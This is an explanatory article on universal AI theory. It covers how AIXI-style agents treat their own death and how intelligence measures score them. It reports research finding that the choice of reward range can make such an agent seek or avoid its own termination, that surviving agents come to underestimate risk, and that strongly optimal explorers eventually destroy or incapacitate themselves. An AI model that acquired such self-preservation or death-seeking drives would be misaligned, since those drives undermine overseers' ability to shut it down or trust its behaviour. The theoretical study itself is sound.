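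Alexander and Hutter also consider taking the absolute value of the score, which would credit an agent for collecting punishments as reliably as another collects rewards. They regard both versions as valid. In the toy measure, the mirror image of the last policy quits if the first step brings a reward and stays if it brings a punishment, so it scores −0.056. With absolute values, the measure rates it as intelligent as the agent that quits after a punishment.

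### Practical tests

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turn the definition into a test that a computer can run. They generate random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and use each program as an environment. Rewards range from −100 to 100, and the first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

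Legg and Veness discard any environment program that needs more than 1,000 computation steps to respond, which removes about a tenth of them, so no environment in this test stops responding partway through a trial. They run each trial for a fixed number of steps and do not discount rewards, because discounting would give the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has learned the most. An early mistake can still fix the agent's reward for the rest of the trial. In a trial of 100,000 steps, such a mistake at step 100 fixes 99.9 per cent of the rewards. But the fixed reward may be high or low, so the test has no general penalty for losing all influence.

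Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test that an examiner can stop at any time and still get an approximate score. To get reliable results from a small sample, they require environments that distinguish between agents, react immediately and have balanced expected scores. According to the forum thread *AIXI-style IQ tests*, their test leaves out games in which the agent can "die", meaning that after one mistake, nothing it does can change its future rewards.

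The thread explains the exclusion as a way to save time. Suppose dying brings a steady reward of 1, while staying alive brings either −1 or 10. An agent that tries dying first, then stays alive and gets −1, may go back to dying and take a long time to discover the 10. One commenter objects that an agent designed to do well on such a test would never consider situations where it might die, and could carry that habit into other settings. A score from a test with this exclusion does not measure how an agent treats its own destruction.

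### The choice of reference machine

The reference machine determines how many bits it takes to describe each environment, and therefore how much each kind of death affects the score. If B took 3 bits and A took 5 on another machine, "always off" would score 0.125 and "never off" 0.031 under the original toy measure. Legg and Hutter expect that switching between simple machines would have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents.

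Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an environment that permanently ends an agent's reward can have a share of the total weight as close to 1 as one likes. They used a version of the measure with an explicit discount and a wider class of environments. They start with any computable policy and define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then choose the weights so that this environment gets a share of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number, and the ordinary mixture gets the rest.

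With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99 per cent of the weight. An agent that deviates can expect a reward of at most 0.0099, even if it would earn the maximum of 1 everywhere else. AIXI with these weights therefore follows the chosen policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Experience cannot change the weights while the agent follows the policy, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture then produce the same percepts with the same probabilities.

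Leike and Hutter call these weights a dogmatic prior, and they call permanent zero reward "hell". The 2007 measure can represent destruction only as hell. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior thus acts as if any disobedience would almost certainly destroy it.

AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it, and they give the example of a policy that does nothing. The proof applies both to a policy that accepts every shutdown and to one that resists every shutdown, as long as the policy is computable. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is highly subjective.

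Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind these results as unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. One could require a short program that translates between the chosen machine and some standard one. The dogmatic machine may well meet this requirement if its policy is as simple as doing nothing. Describing the dogmatic machine on the standard one takes little more than a description of the standard machine, the policy and ε, and translating in the other direction takes only about 7 bits if ε = 0.01. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

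Some evidence suggests that ordinary machines behave better. In Legg and Veness's longest trials, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected, from random play at the bottom to an approximation of AIXI at the top. The results were similar when the researchers changed the number of different symbols the machine could write on its tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, or reversed the order of the observation and the reward. But these were all variants of one machine, and Legg and Veness count the result as a single data point.

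Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine can be useful, since a machine on which chess is easy to program would give a measure of chess ability. They also offer their symmetry condition as one way to narrow the choice of machine. Under this condition, an agent that does nothing would score exactly 0 because it ignores its rewards, so doing nothing could not be the most intelligent policy. The condition does not fix the scores of policies that respond to rewards, and their ranking would still depend on the machine.

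## Why does AIXI avoid death under one reward scale and seek it under another?

The Legg–Hutter measure of 2007 covers only environments in which another percept always arrives. AIXI also considers environments that may stop sending percepts. The probabilities of the next percepts can then add up to less than 1, and whether AIXI seeks or avoids death depends on how its value formula treats the missing probability.

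### Programs that stop producing output

AIXI's simplicity-weighted mixture is a form of Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that no algorithm can list all the computable probability measures and nothing else, although these are the obvious candidates for the mixture. A probability measure's probabilities for the next percept always add up to exactly 1.

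An algorithm also cannot start with all programs and filter out the ones that don't define probability measures. For any program P, we can write an environment that first runs P to its end and then sends percepts forever. This environment is a probability measure only if P halts. A filter that recognised probability measures would therefore reveal whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

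No program can list every computable measure over sequences of bits, however cleverly it is written. Suppose one could. Another program could then compute a weighted mixture of the listed measures and generate a sequence by always choosing the bit that the mixture makes less likely. The mixture's probability for this sequence would shrink towards zero as the sequence grew. But the sequence is computable, so the list would include a measure that gives it probability 1. The mixture's probability for the sequence could then never fall below that measure's positive weight, which contradicts its shrinking towards zero.

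The usual remedy is to include the defective programs as well. Each program then defines a semimeasure, which assigns probabilities to sequences but allows the probabilities of a sequence's continuations to sum to less than that of the sequence itself. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, gives a simple example. A source produces nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise produces fair coin tosses forever. The empty sequence has probability 1, but "0" and "1" have probability 1/4 each, so half the probability is lost at the first step and none after that.

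A computer can approximate a semimeasure of this kind from below by running the program for longer and longer and adding up the probability of the outputs produced so far. These estimates never decrease, and mathematicians call a quantity that a program can approach this way lower semicomputable. However, the computer can never determine whether the probability still missing belongs to a slow calculation or an endless loop.

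AIXI's mixture inherits these gaps. Suppose that three programs are consistent with the history so far. The first has weight 0.5 and predicts a reward of 1, the second has weight 0.3 and predicts a reward of 0, and the third has weight 0.2 but has entered a loop and will never output anything more. The mixture then gives probability 0.5 to a reward of 1 and 0.3 to a reward of 0, and does not assign the remaining 0.2 to any percept.

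### Missing probability as the chance of death

The semimeasure loss is the probability missing at one step. For an environment ν, after a history h and an action a, it is

loss = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over every possible next percept e. In the example with three programs the loss is 0.2, which Martin and colleagues read as a 20 per cent chance of dying at this step. An agent's policy takes a history that ends in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the policy has nothing to work on, so the agent can never act again. The definition is general, because for any sequence of death probabilities one can find a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

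An environment could contain both missing probability (the probabilities of the next percept sum to less than 1) and an absorbing state (one the agent can never leave), so it seems to allow two kinds of death. Martin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that a given policy has the same value under either kind if the absorbing state's reward is always 0.

The proof takes any environment μ that may stop and constructs a second environment μ′ that never does. The new environment has one extra percept, which means "dead" and carries a reward of 0. The original percepts keep their probabilities, and the dead percept gets whatever probability was missing in μ, so the total is 1. Once the dead percept appears, it appears at every later step with certainty.

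Every policy has the same value in μ′ as in μ. At each step in μ′, the agent receives either a normal percept or the dead one. Normal percepts have the same probabilities and rewards as in μ, so they contribute the same amount to the value. The dead percept has reward 0, so it contributes nothing. The best policy is therefore the same in both environments.

Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the run. The agent receives the reward at step k only if it survives all k steps, which has probability 0.8ᵏ. The expected reward at that step is therefore 0.8ᵏ in μ. It is the same in μ′, where the possibility that the agent has died adds (1 − 0.8ᵏ) × 0 = 0.

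An agent can thus respond to the risk of death without explicitly representing death. Martin and colleagues note that designers who inspected such an agent might find nothing in it that corresponds to death. Nor would they find a reward of 0 written down for dying, although the agent behaves as if there were one.

### Certain death with positive and negative rewards

Martin and colleagues next consider AIμ, an agent that already knows the true environment and picks the action with the highest value. If an action leads to certain death, no percept follows it, so every term in the action's value is multiplied by a probability of 0, and the value is 0 whatever the range of rewards. They assume that at least one action has a value other than 0, since otherwise the agent might have no reason to prefer one action over another.

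Certain death has a value of exactly 0 under both reward scales. Theorem 7 covers rewards that are never negative, so no action can have a value below 0. If some action has a nonzero value, that value must be positive, so AIμ chooses that action over a fatal one. Theorem 8 covers rewards that are always negative. Any action that leaves some chance of another percept then has a value below 0, so AIμ takes a fatal action if one is available.

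AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it uses the loss of its mixture to estimate the risk of death. This estimate never reaches 1, because the mixture always includes some program that sends a percept after the action in question. AIXI therefore weighs only partial risks, and here too the range of rewards can determine whether it seeks death or avoids it.

In this example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and never ends the run. The risky action gives a reward of 0.4 and has a 20 per cent chance of ending the run because no percept arrives. The table compares always taking the safe action with always taking the risky one, before and after a designer subtracts 1 from every reward.

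| Rewards | Value of the safe action | Value of the risky action | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 5.00 | 1.14 | safe |
| −0.5 and −0.6 | −5.00 | −1.71 | risky |

On the second scale the agent chooses an action that is worse at every step it survives, because it offers a way out.

### A zero that nobody chose

Researchers normally treat the scale of rewards as arbitrary, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, state the condition for this. One can multiply rewards by a constant and add another without changing the best policy if the environment is a probability measure. (The multiplier has to be positive, or good and bad would change places.)

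If percepts can stop, subtracting a constant affects only the rewards that arrive, as in an episodic task. Subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the value of the safe action in the table by 10, but lowers the value of the risky one by only 0.8/(1 − 0.72), or about 2.86. Multiplying rewards by a positive number doesn't change how the actions rank, because the value of death stays at 0 and every other value is multiplied by the same number.

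In an episodic task, a programmer writes the rule that ends the episode and can attach a reward or penalty to it, as Naderi and colleagues did when their agent kept walking into lava. In AIXI, the endings come from programs in the mixture that stop producing output. A designer who chooses rewards between −1 and 0, perhaps because they are easier to read as penalties, also makes death the best possible outcome instead of the worst. Martin and colleagues conclude that the reward range controls the strength of the agent's self-preservation drive, and they suggest that a safety mechanism could use this.

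The designer can also set the value of a missing reward explicitly. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) do this in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* for a cautious variant of AIXI whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. They use a default of 0 for simplicity but expect their results to hold for any default between 1 and a large negative number, −L. They also describe a version in which the agent's models contain only rewards from 0 to 1 and any missing reward counts as −L.

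The choice of default matters a great deal when L is large. Suppose L is 99, and the agent expects a reward of 1 at every step except for a 2 per cent chance that the percepts stop immediately. Ebtekar and Cohen express value as a weighted average of future rewards, so this prospect is worth 0.98 with a default of 0, and 0.98 − 1.98 = −1 with a default of −99. Their agent hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, whenever its expected value drops to −1 or lower, so changing the default would be enough to make it give up control.

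Whether a dead agent keeps the rewards it has already earned also depends on the formula for value. Hutter's original definition of AIXI's value, from 2005, is iterative: it adds up rewards over histories that reach a distant horizon, then moves the horizon towards infinity. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes this definition as the natural adaptation of the search that game-playing programs use. Histories that end before the horizon drop out of the sum, so an agent that collects a reward of 1 and then certainly dies gets a value of 0. Under the recursive definition, which Martin and colleagues use, the reward still counts.

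The recursive definition is also easier to approximate. Leike and Hutter asked whether AIXI is limit computable, meaning that a program could produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even if there is no way to tell when they have settled. They showed that when the future is endless, an agent that comes within a small margin of the best value is limit computable under the recursive definition but not under the iterative one.

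### Missing probability as ignorance

Calling the missing probability a chance of death assumes that a program that stops producing output is predicting the end of the history. One could also say that the program has stopped making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter had to address this question in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* because they wanted AIXI to pursue goals other than reward. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to an entire history of actions and percepts. If histories can end, the function must cover finite histories as well as infinite ones.

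On the death reading, the designer therefore chooses a utility for every way the history might end. One option is the sum of the rewards received so far, which gives the usual value. Another could add a bonus or a penalty for ending. Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can change the utility only slightly. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. They give the example of an agent that can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t. The agent can always earn a slightly larger reward by waiting one more step, but it earns nothing if it never presses.

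On the ignorance reading, the history continues, but the agent's model doesn't specify how, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. A semimeasure then represents a family of probability measures, each of which distributes the missing probability differently. This approach comes from the theory of imprecise probability, which some researchers use when the truth may not be among an agent's hypotheses.

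A family of measures gives a range of expected values, so the agent needs a rule for choosing among them. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for the semimeasures in their paper equals the lowest expected value that any member of the family gives. An agent that maximises it picks the policy whose lowest expected value is highest.

Suppose a policy earns a total reward of 3 with probability 0.5 and a total of 1 with probability 0.3, while the remaining 0.2 of probability is missing from the start. The integral counts the missing probability as the worst case, which is the lowest total that any history can earn. If that total is 0, the integral is 1.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.8. If it is 0.5, the integral is 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.9.

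Wyeth and Hutter proved that the worst-case value equals the usual recursive value if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation of a history then gives zero reward forever, so, like ending the history, it adds nothing to the reward the agent has already received. They describe the match as almost a coincidence, and it disappears on other reward scales. Ignorance is better than death if the lowest reward is positive, because even the worst continuation adds some reward, but it is worse than death if negative rewards are possible.

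It follows from the definition of the worst-case reading that shifting the reward scale doesn't change which action the agent prefers. Subtracting 1 from every reward also subtracts 1 from the lowest possible reward, which this reading assigns to the missing probability. In the example with the safe and risky actions, let the original rewards range from 0 to 1. The risky action is worth 1.14 before the shift, as it was on the death reading. After the shift, each missing reward counts as −1, so the risky action is worth −8.86, which is 10 less, and the safe action is still better at −5. An agent of this kind never strictly prefers an action that leads to certain silence, whatever reward range the designer picks. The switch from avoiding death to seeking it therefore requires the death reading as well as the semimeasure.

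### What each reading does to computability

Wyeth and Hutter were surprised to find that the worst-case value can be easier to approximate. If the utility function is continuous and lower semicomputable, a program can approach the worst-case value from below with estimates that never fall. Running the environment for longer accounts for some of the probability that had seemed to be missing. That probability moves from the worst continuation to one that is at least as good, so the estimate stays the same or rises.

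On the death reading, the estimates of the value may fall as well as rise if some rewards are negative. Newly discovered probability of a punishment lowers the estimate, because that probability previously counted as death, which has value 0. The value is therefore not lower semicomputable in general. If rewards are never negative and include 0, the two readings agree and this problem doesn't arise.

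Lower semicomputability has limited practical advantage. Leike and Hutter's approximation to AIXI needs only limit computability, a weaker property, so it gains nothing from lower semicomputability. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that lower semicomputability might help show that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with bounded running time and program length, converges. Updating on a history the agent has already observed can also remove lower semicomputability, although an agent can avoid this by sticking to a policy that was optimal from the start.

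### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the usual value with an environment they call "perilous". The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 is safe, but action 2 ends the interaction half the time, before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ, so the weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1.

Always taking action 1 is worth 1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has a chance of 1/2ᵗ of still being there to receive the reward at step t. Counting death as zero, its value is

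2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

Caution therefore has the higher value, 1 compared with 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter calculate these two values. The values for the other readings are derived from the same set-up.

Take the worst-case reading first, with 1 and 2 as the only possible rewards. When the model stops making predictions, the worst that can happen is a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The interaction stops at step t with probability 1/2ᵗ, and the weights from step t onwards add up to 2/2ᵗ. The missing probability is therefore worth

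1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/4 + … = 2/3

Adding this to the 2/3 from rewards that do arrive gives action 2 a value of 4/3, compared with 1 for action 1, so the agent takes the risk. Even the worst outcome of action 2 gives the same reward as action 1.

Renormalising gives the risky policy a still higher value. This method, which goes back to Solomonoff, divides the probability of each possible percept by the sum of those probabilities, so that they add up to 1. After action 2, the only possible percept has probability 1/2, so dividing by the sum, also 1/2, raises its probability to 1. Action 2 now seems to give a reward of 2 forever, and the risky policy has twice the value of the safe one.

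| Treatment of the missing half | Always action 2 | Always action 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth zero | 2/3 | 1 | action 1 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 4/3 | 1 | action 2 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1 | action 1 |
| Renormalised | 2 | 1 | action 2 |
| Hutter's iterative definition | 0 | 1 | action 1 |

The third row differs from the second only because the list of possible rewards includes 0. Including 0 reverses the decision even though the perilous environment never gives that reward. A worst-case agent's decision therefore doesn't change when the whole scale shifts, but it can change with the lowest reward its designer allows for. The last row is 0 because an agent that keeps taking action 2 is certain to stop eventually, and the iterative definition counts only histories that continue.

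On the death reading, the agent can also switch from the safe policy to the risky one while all rewards are still positive. It switches once the designer has subtracted more than 0.5 from both rewards. If the designer subtracts 0.6, for example, action 1 gives a reward of 0.4 and action 2 gives 1.4. The safe policy is then worth 0.4, and the risky one is worth a third of 1.4, or about 0.47. Theorem 7 still holds, because it only guarantees that the agent avoids certain death, and the agent might survive action 2.

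Which mistake loses more reward depends on what the missing half really is. If it is death, an agent that renormalises expects 2 but gets 2/3 on average, less than the safe 1. If the model has merely broken down and action 2 would continue to yield 2, the agent that avoids death gets 1 instead of 2.

### Doubts about both readings

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions* (2025), a summary of the paper, Wyeth also writes that he does not think the death interpretation has been sufficiently justified.

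A program that stops producing percepts doesn't necessarily predict the agent's destruction. A program that loops forever after the millionth percept takes few bits to write, so such programs carry some weight, although the millionth percept need not pose any threat to the machine that runs the agent. However, a program that correctly models the destruction of that machine could keep producing percepts, with blank observations and zero reward.

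Results on prediction give some support to the ignorance reading. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum reports that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that Solomonoff's semimeasure can fail to learn even this simple rule, whereas the normalised version learns it. So in a sequence that never ends, the missing probability can be a defect, and redistributing it improves the predictions. The result does not settle how to treat sequences that might end.

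Wyeth and Hutter are not satisfied with their own alternative either. Treating the loss as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a normalisation with a good philosophical argument behind it. They see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. Suppose two programs have equal weight. One predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while the other gives probability 1/2 to a reward of 0 and leaves the rest unassigned. Normalising the mixture gives the reward of 1 a probability of 2/3, but normalising each program before mixing gives it 1/2. AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation that announced its launch in July 2026, lists the choice of normalisation among its open questions.

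Another option is to build the mixture so that no probability is lost. Wyeth (2026) proved in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* that a limit-computable mixture of all the computable measures exists. An older mixture, which Leike and Hutter discuss, discards the contribution of programs that don't produce endless output, and it is not limit computable. Wyeth's algorithm instead repairs defective programs. It runs each program in stages and records what it has established about the probabilities of sequences. If the program gets stuck or gives inconsistent probabilities, a fixed rule fills in the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm leaves a program unchanged if it already computes a measure.

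The repairs are correct only in the limit, so this is consistent with the proof that no algorithm can list the computable measures. At any finite time, the algorithm may still be treating a slow program as a stuck one. Solomonoff's mixture also predicts some sequences better than the new mixture does. But the probabilities that AIXI needs for its next prediction are only limit computable under both mixtures, so Wyeth considers the new one a reasonable alternative.

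Kusum describes another way to fill the gaps, using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When a program might fail to produce a next bit, the oracle's answers determine how to divide the missing probability between 0 and 1.

An AIXI built on either kind of mixture would have no semimeasure loss, so death would not carry an implicit reward of 0. It could still consider environments in which its destruction leads to the same percept forever, but each of these would have to specify the reward in that percept. One might give a reward of 0, another −1, and a third whatever the agent was earning before. Shifting every reward by the same amount, including those after destruction, would no longer change the best policy, provided each environment kept its weight. Whether the agent avoided death would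 depend on how much weight it gave to each of these environments.

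## Can a learning agent find out that it is mortal?

Martin and colleagues define death as the step at which the agent receives no percept, so AIXI can learn only from histories in which it survived. They call this an observation selection effect.

### Why survival looks like safety

Suppose each step in some world ends the agent's run with probability 0.1. Renormalising the percept probabilities gives a safe version of this world, with the same percepts in the same proportions but no chance of stopping. The probability that a percept arrives at each step is 1 in the safe world and 0.9 in the risky one, so by Bayes' rule each arrival multiplies the agent's odds of the risky world against the safe one by 0.9. If the agent starts with even odds, surviving 50 steps brings them to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 to 194.

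| Steps survived | Odds, risky to safe | Agent's estimate of the next step's risk | True risk in the risky world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 to 2.9 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 1 to 194 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 100 | 1 to 37,600 | 0.0003% | 10% |

The agent's reasoning is correct. Suppose 194 copies of it start in each world. After 50 steps, all 194 copies in the safe world are still running, but only about one is in the risky world. A copy that knows only that it is still running should therefore put the odds that it is in the safe world at 194 to 1. The survivor in the risky world assigns the same odds and is misled, because its next step is as dangerous as its first.

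Martin and colleagues' Theorem 10 generalises this calculation. The ratio of AIXI's weight on the true, risky environment to its weight on the safe twin never rises, and it falls whenever AIXI survives a step that carried some risk. This is because only AIXI's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and AIXI cannot update its weights after it dies.

Theorem 9 shows that in a safe environment, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death goes to zero whatever actions it takes, because its predictions converge on the truth. By Theorem 11, the estimate also goes to zero in a risky environment, along the agent's own path. The proof uses the fact that the safe twin of a computable environment is itself computable, so AIXI's mixture includes it. Solomonoff's bound limits the total expected squared error between the mixture's predictions and the twin's to K ln 2, where K is the twin's Kolmogorov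 complexity. For a twin of 100 bits, that total is about 69 over an endless run, so the errors must shrink to zero. Since the twin never predicts death, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death must go to zero too. This argument depends on AIXI's particular simplicity weights, while Theorems 9 and 10 also hold for similar agents with other weights.

With a constant 10 per cent risk of death at each step, an agent survives nine steps on average and has zero chance of living forever. No actual agent would reach the limit in Theorem 11, so the finite figures in the table matter more. If an agent does have some chance of living forever, the risk on its path must fade towards zero, and then an estimate near zero is eventually correct.

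Watching other machines break down gives AIXI evidence for worlds in which machines break down, but each of those worlds has a counterpart that fits the same evidence and in which AIXI never stops. The counterpart may take a few more bits to describe, which gives it a lower starting weight. If it takes ten more bits, the world in which AIXI can break down starts out 1,024 times as likely. At a risk of 10 per cent a step, surviving 66 steps is enough to cancel that advantage. At 0.1 per cent a step, it takes nearly 7,000, so an agent that faces only small risks stays wary for longer.

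The false estimate can change what an agent does. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9 and it chooses at each step between a safe action that pays 0.5 and a doubtful one that pays 0.6. In the risky world, the doubtful action has a one in ten chance of ending the run before the reward arrives. Always taking the safe action is worth 5, while always taking the doubtful one is worth 6 in the safe twin and 2.84 in the risky world. An agent that considers the two worlds equally likely values the doubtful action at 4.42, so it takes the safe one. But suppose only the doubtful action was available for the first eight steps, and the agent survived. It now puts the odds at 2.3 to 1 in favour of the safe twin and values the doubtful action at 5.05. It therefore keeps taking that action once the safe one is available, even though the doubtful action is still worth only 2.84 if the world is the risky one.

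### The cliff

An agent that has a safe option from the start may never go through this process. In an example from Martin and colleagues, the agent can either take an action that is certain to keep it alive or jump off a cliff and die. AIXI never jumps. While it stays on top, it receives the same percepts whether jumping is fatal or harmless, so the odds it assigns to the two possibilities do not change. If it starts out 90 per cent sure that the jump would kill it, it is still 90 per cent sure after a million steps.

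AIXI's estimated chance of dying therefore goes to zero for the actions it takes, but can stay high for an action it avoids. Martin and colleagues describe this as the difference between learning that one will live forever and learning that one is immortal. To become sure that it is immortal, AIXI would have to take deadly risks and survive them. Survival can weaken AIXI's belief that it is mortal or leave that belief unchanged, but cannot create it.

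### Agents that have to try everything

In *Curiosity*, Cohen and colleagues describe how one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and did not test it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on a great deal by being cautious. They tell the story because a well-known standard for learning agents would have required him to jump.

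Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, set out that standard. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as the history h grows. V(h) is the value of the agent's policy from that history onwards, and V*(h) is the value of the best policy for an agent that knows the environment. Both are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A weaker version asks only that the gap go to zero on average, so the agent may go on making bad mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

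Lattimore and Hutter used a small example to show how demanding strong asymptotic optimality is. In one world, pressing "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing "down" gives nothing. To be strongly optimal there, an agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" presses. But a second world looks the same until the agent has made a long unbroken run of "down" presses, after which "down" always gives a reward of 1. An agent that no longer makes such runs never discovers this. They concluded that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI met the weaker version, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it does not, because it eventually stops exploring.

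An agent that acts partly at random can do better, because it can explore less and less often without ever stopping. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) built Inq (short for "inquisitive"), the first agent to reach the strong standard in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. Inq is more likely to carry out an experiment the more it expects to learn from it about which environment it is in. The proof assumes that the agent does not become more and more far-sighted as it ages.

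Cohen and colleagues then proved a theorem about agents that meet this standard, using what they call the No Heaven assumption: in the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward from then on. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or eventually lose any real opportunity to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning it can no longer destroy itself. A slightly weaker result holds for the weaker standard.

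The proof relies mainly on a lemma called "Try Everything". Under this lemma, if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, then for every plan a computer could carry out and every length of time, the agent will infinitely often follow that plan for that long, starting from that situation.

To see why, suppose the agent tries the plan only five times. Consider a second environment that matches the true one until the agent completes the plan a sixth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent's guarantee must cover it. Because the agent never makes a sixth attempt, it observes the same things and receives the same rewards in both environments. In the second environment, a sixth attempt would be worth nearly 1 every time the situation recurs. The agent receives less than that, because the true environment offers no permanent maximum reward. Its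 shortfall therefore keeps returning and does not shrink to zero, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any other finite number of attempts.

If the agent keeps meeting situations in which some plan would destroy it with probability at least ε, the lemma implies that it will carry out such a plan again and again. Its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so with ε = 0.01 it has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 459 attempts. The agent avoids destruction only if such situations stop arising, and then it counts as incapacitated.

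The proof applies even to careful, well-informed agents. Even if an agent had overwhelming evidence that a plan was deadly, the guarantee would still require another attempt, because some computable world rewards the plan. The No Heaven assumption also limits the result less than it appears to, since it permits maximal rewards infinitely often, provided they don't fill most of the period the agent cares about. Cohen and colleagues note that Inq and the other known agents of this kind try everything even in environments where the assumption fails.

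The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will die, however, and that could be far in the future. If an agent tries a certain plan with probability 1/t at step t, and each attempt has a one in a hundred chance of killing it, it will eventually die with probability 1. But by step one million it has made only about 14 attempts on average, and its chance of having died is about 13 per cent. That chance doesn't reach one half until roughly step 10³⁰. An asymptotically optimal agent would need to explore more than this in general environments, where important events may come at ever longer intervals.

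### Why a trapped agent counts as optimal

An agent that has ruined its prospects still meets the standard. Suppose its first action drops it into a pit where every reward is 0 whatever it does. From then on V(h) is 0, and so is V*(h), because the best policy also has to start from the pit. The gap between them is zero, so the agent is by definition behaving optimally. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out when they introduced the standard, and thought it an unavoidable consequence of learning in worlds that contain traps.

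Regret is a stricter measure. It is the difference between what the agent earned over its whole run and what a better policy would have earned from the same starting point, so a fall into the pit counts fully. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in forgiving worlds fall into traps in worlds that have them. Cohen and colleagues regard their own result as more serious because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement. The agent is doomed even when it only has to do as well as it can from wherever it ends up.

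### The agent that stops exploring

AIXI avoids this fate by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues show how with a simplified agent that, like AIXI, maximises its expected reward given its beliefs. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to the rewards starting at step i, so 1/4 for i = 0. Its discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

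At step 0, never exploring is worth 0.5. If the agent tries action 1 once, there is a 1/4 chance that it pays straight away and forever. Otherwise the agent loses one step's reward and returns to action 0. The value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so an agent with these beliefs should explore. Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Even if we assume that in all the remaining cases another try would bring the maximum value of 1, a later try is worth at most

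102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than the 0.5 from leaving action 1 alone. The agent never tries it again. If action 1 starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent goes on earning half of what it could, and its gap from the best policy never closes.

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, given what continued exploration leads to. But the safety of such an agent depends on its beliefs. It may judge a fatal experiment worthwhile early on, just as the agent in the example judged a harmless one worthwhile, and extreme prior weights can make it stop too early or explore the wrong things. Other work treats AIXI's failure to keep exploring as a defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes adding exploration such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts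 for a while as if it were the true one. This makes the agent asymptotically optimal in the weaker sense, so the destruction theorem applies to it.

The newest universal agents face the same difficulty. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe AIQI, the first universal agent that predicts its own future reward without a model of the environment. They prove that its value eventually comes within a chosen margin ε of the best possible value if its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. They measure both values from the history the agent has reached, so the two are equal for an AIQI at the bottom of the pit, and the guarantee is satisfied. In their setting the agent always receives another percept, so death can appear only as a trap of this kind.

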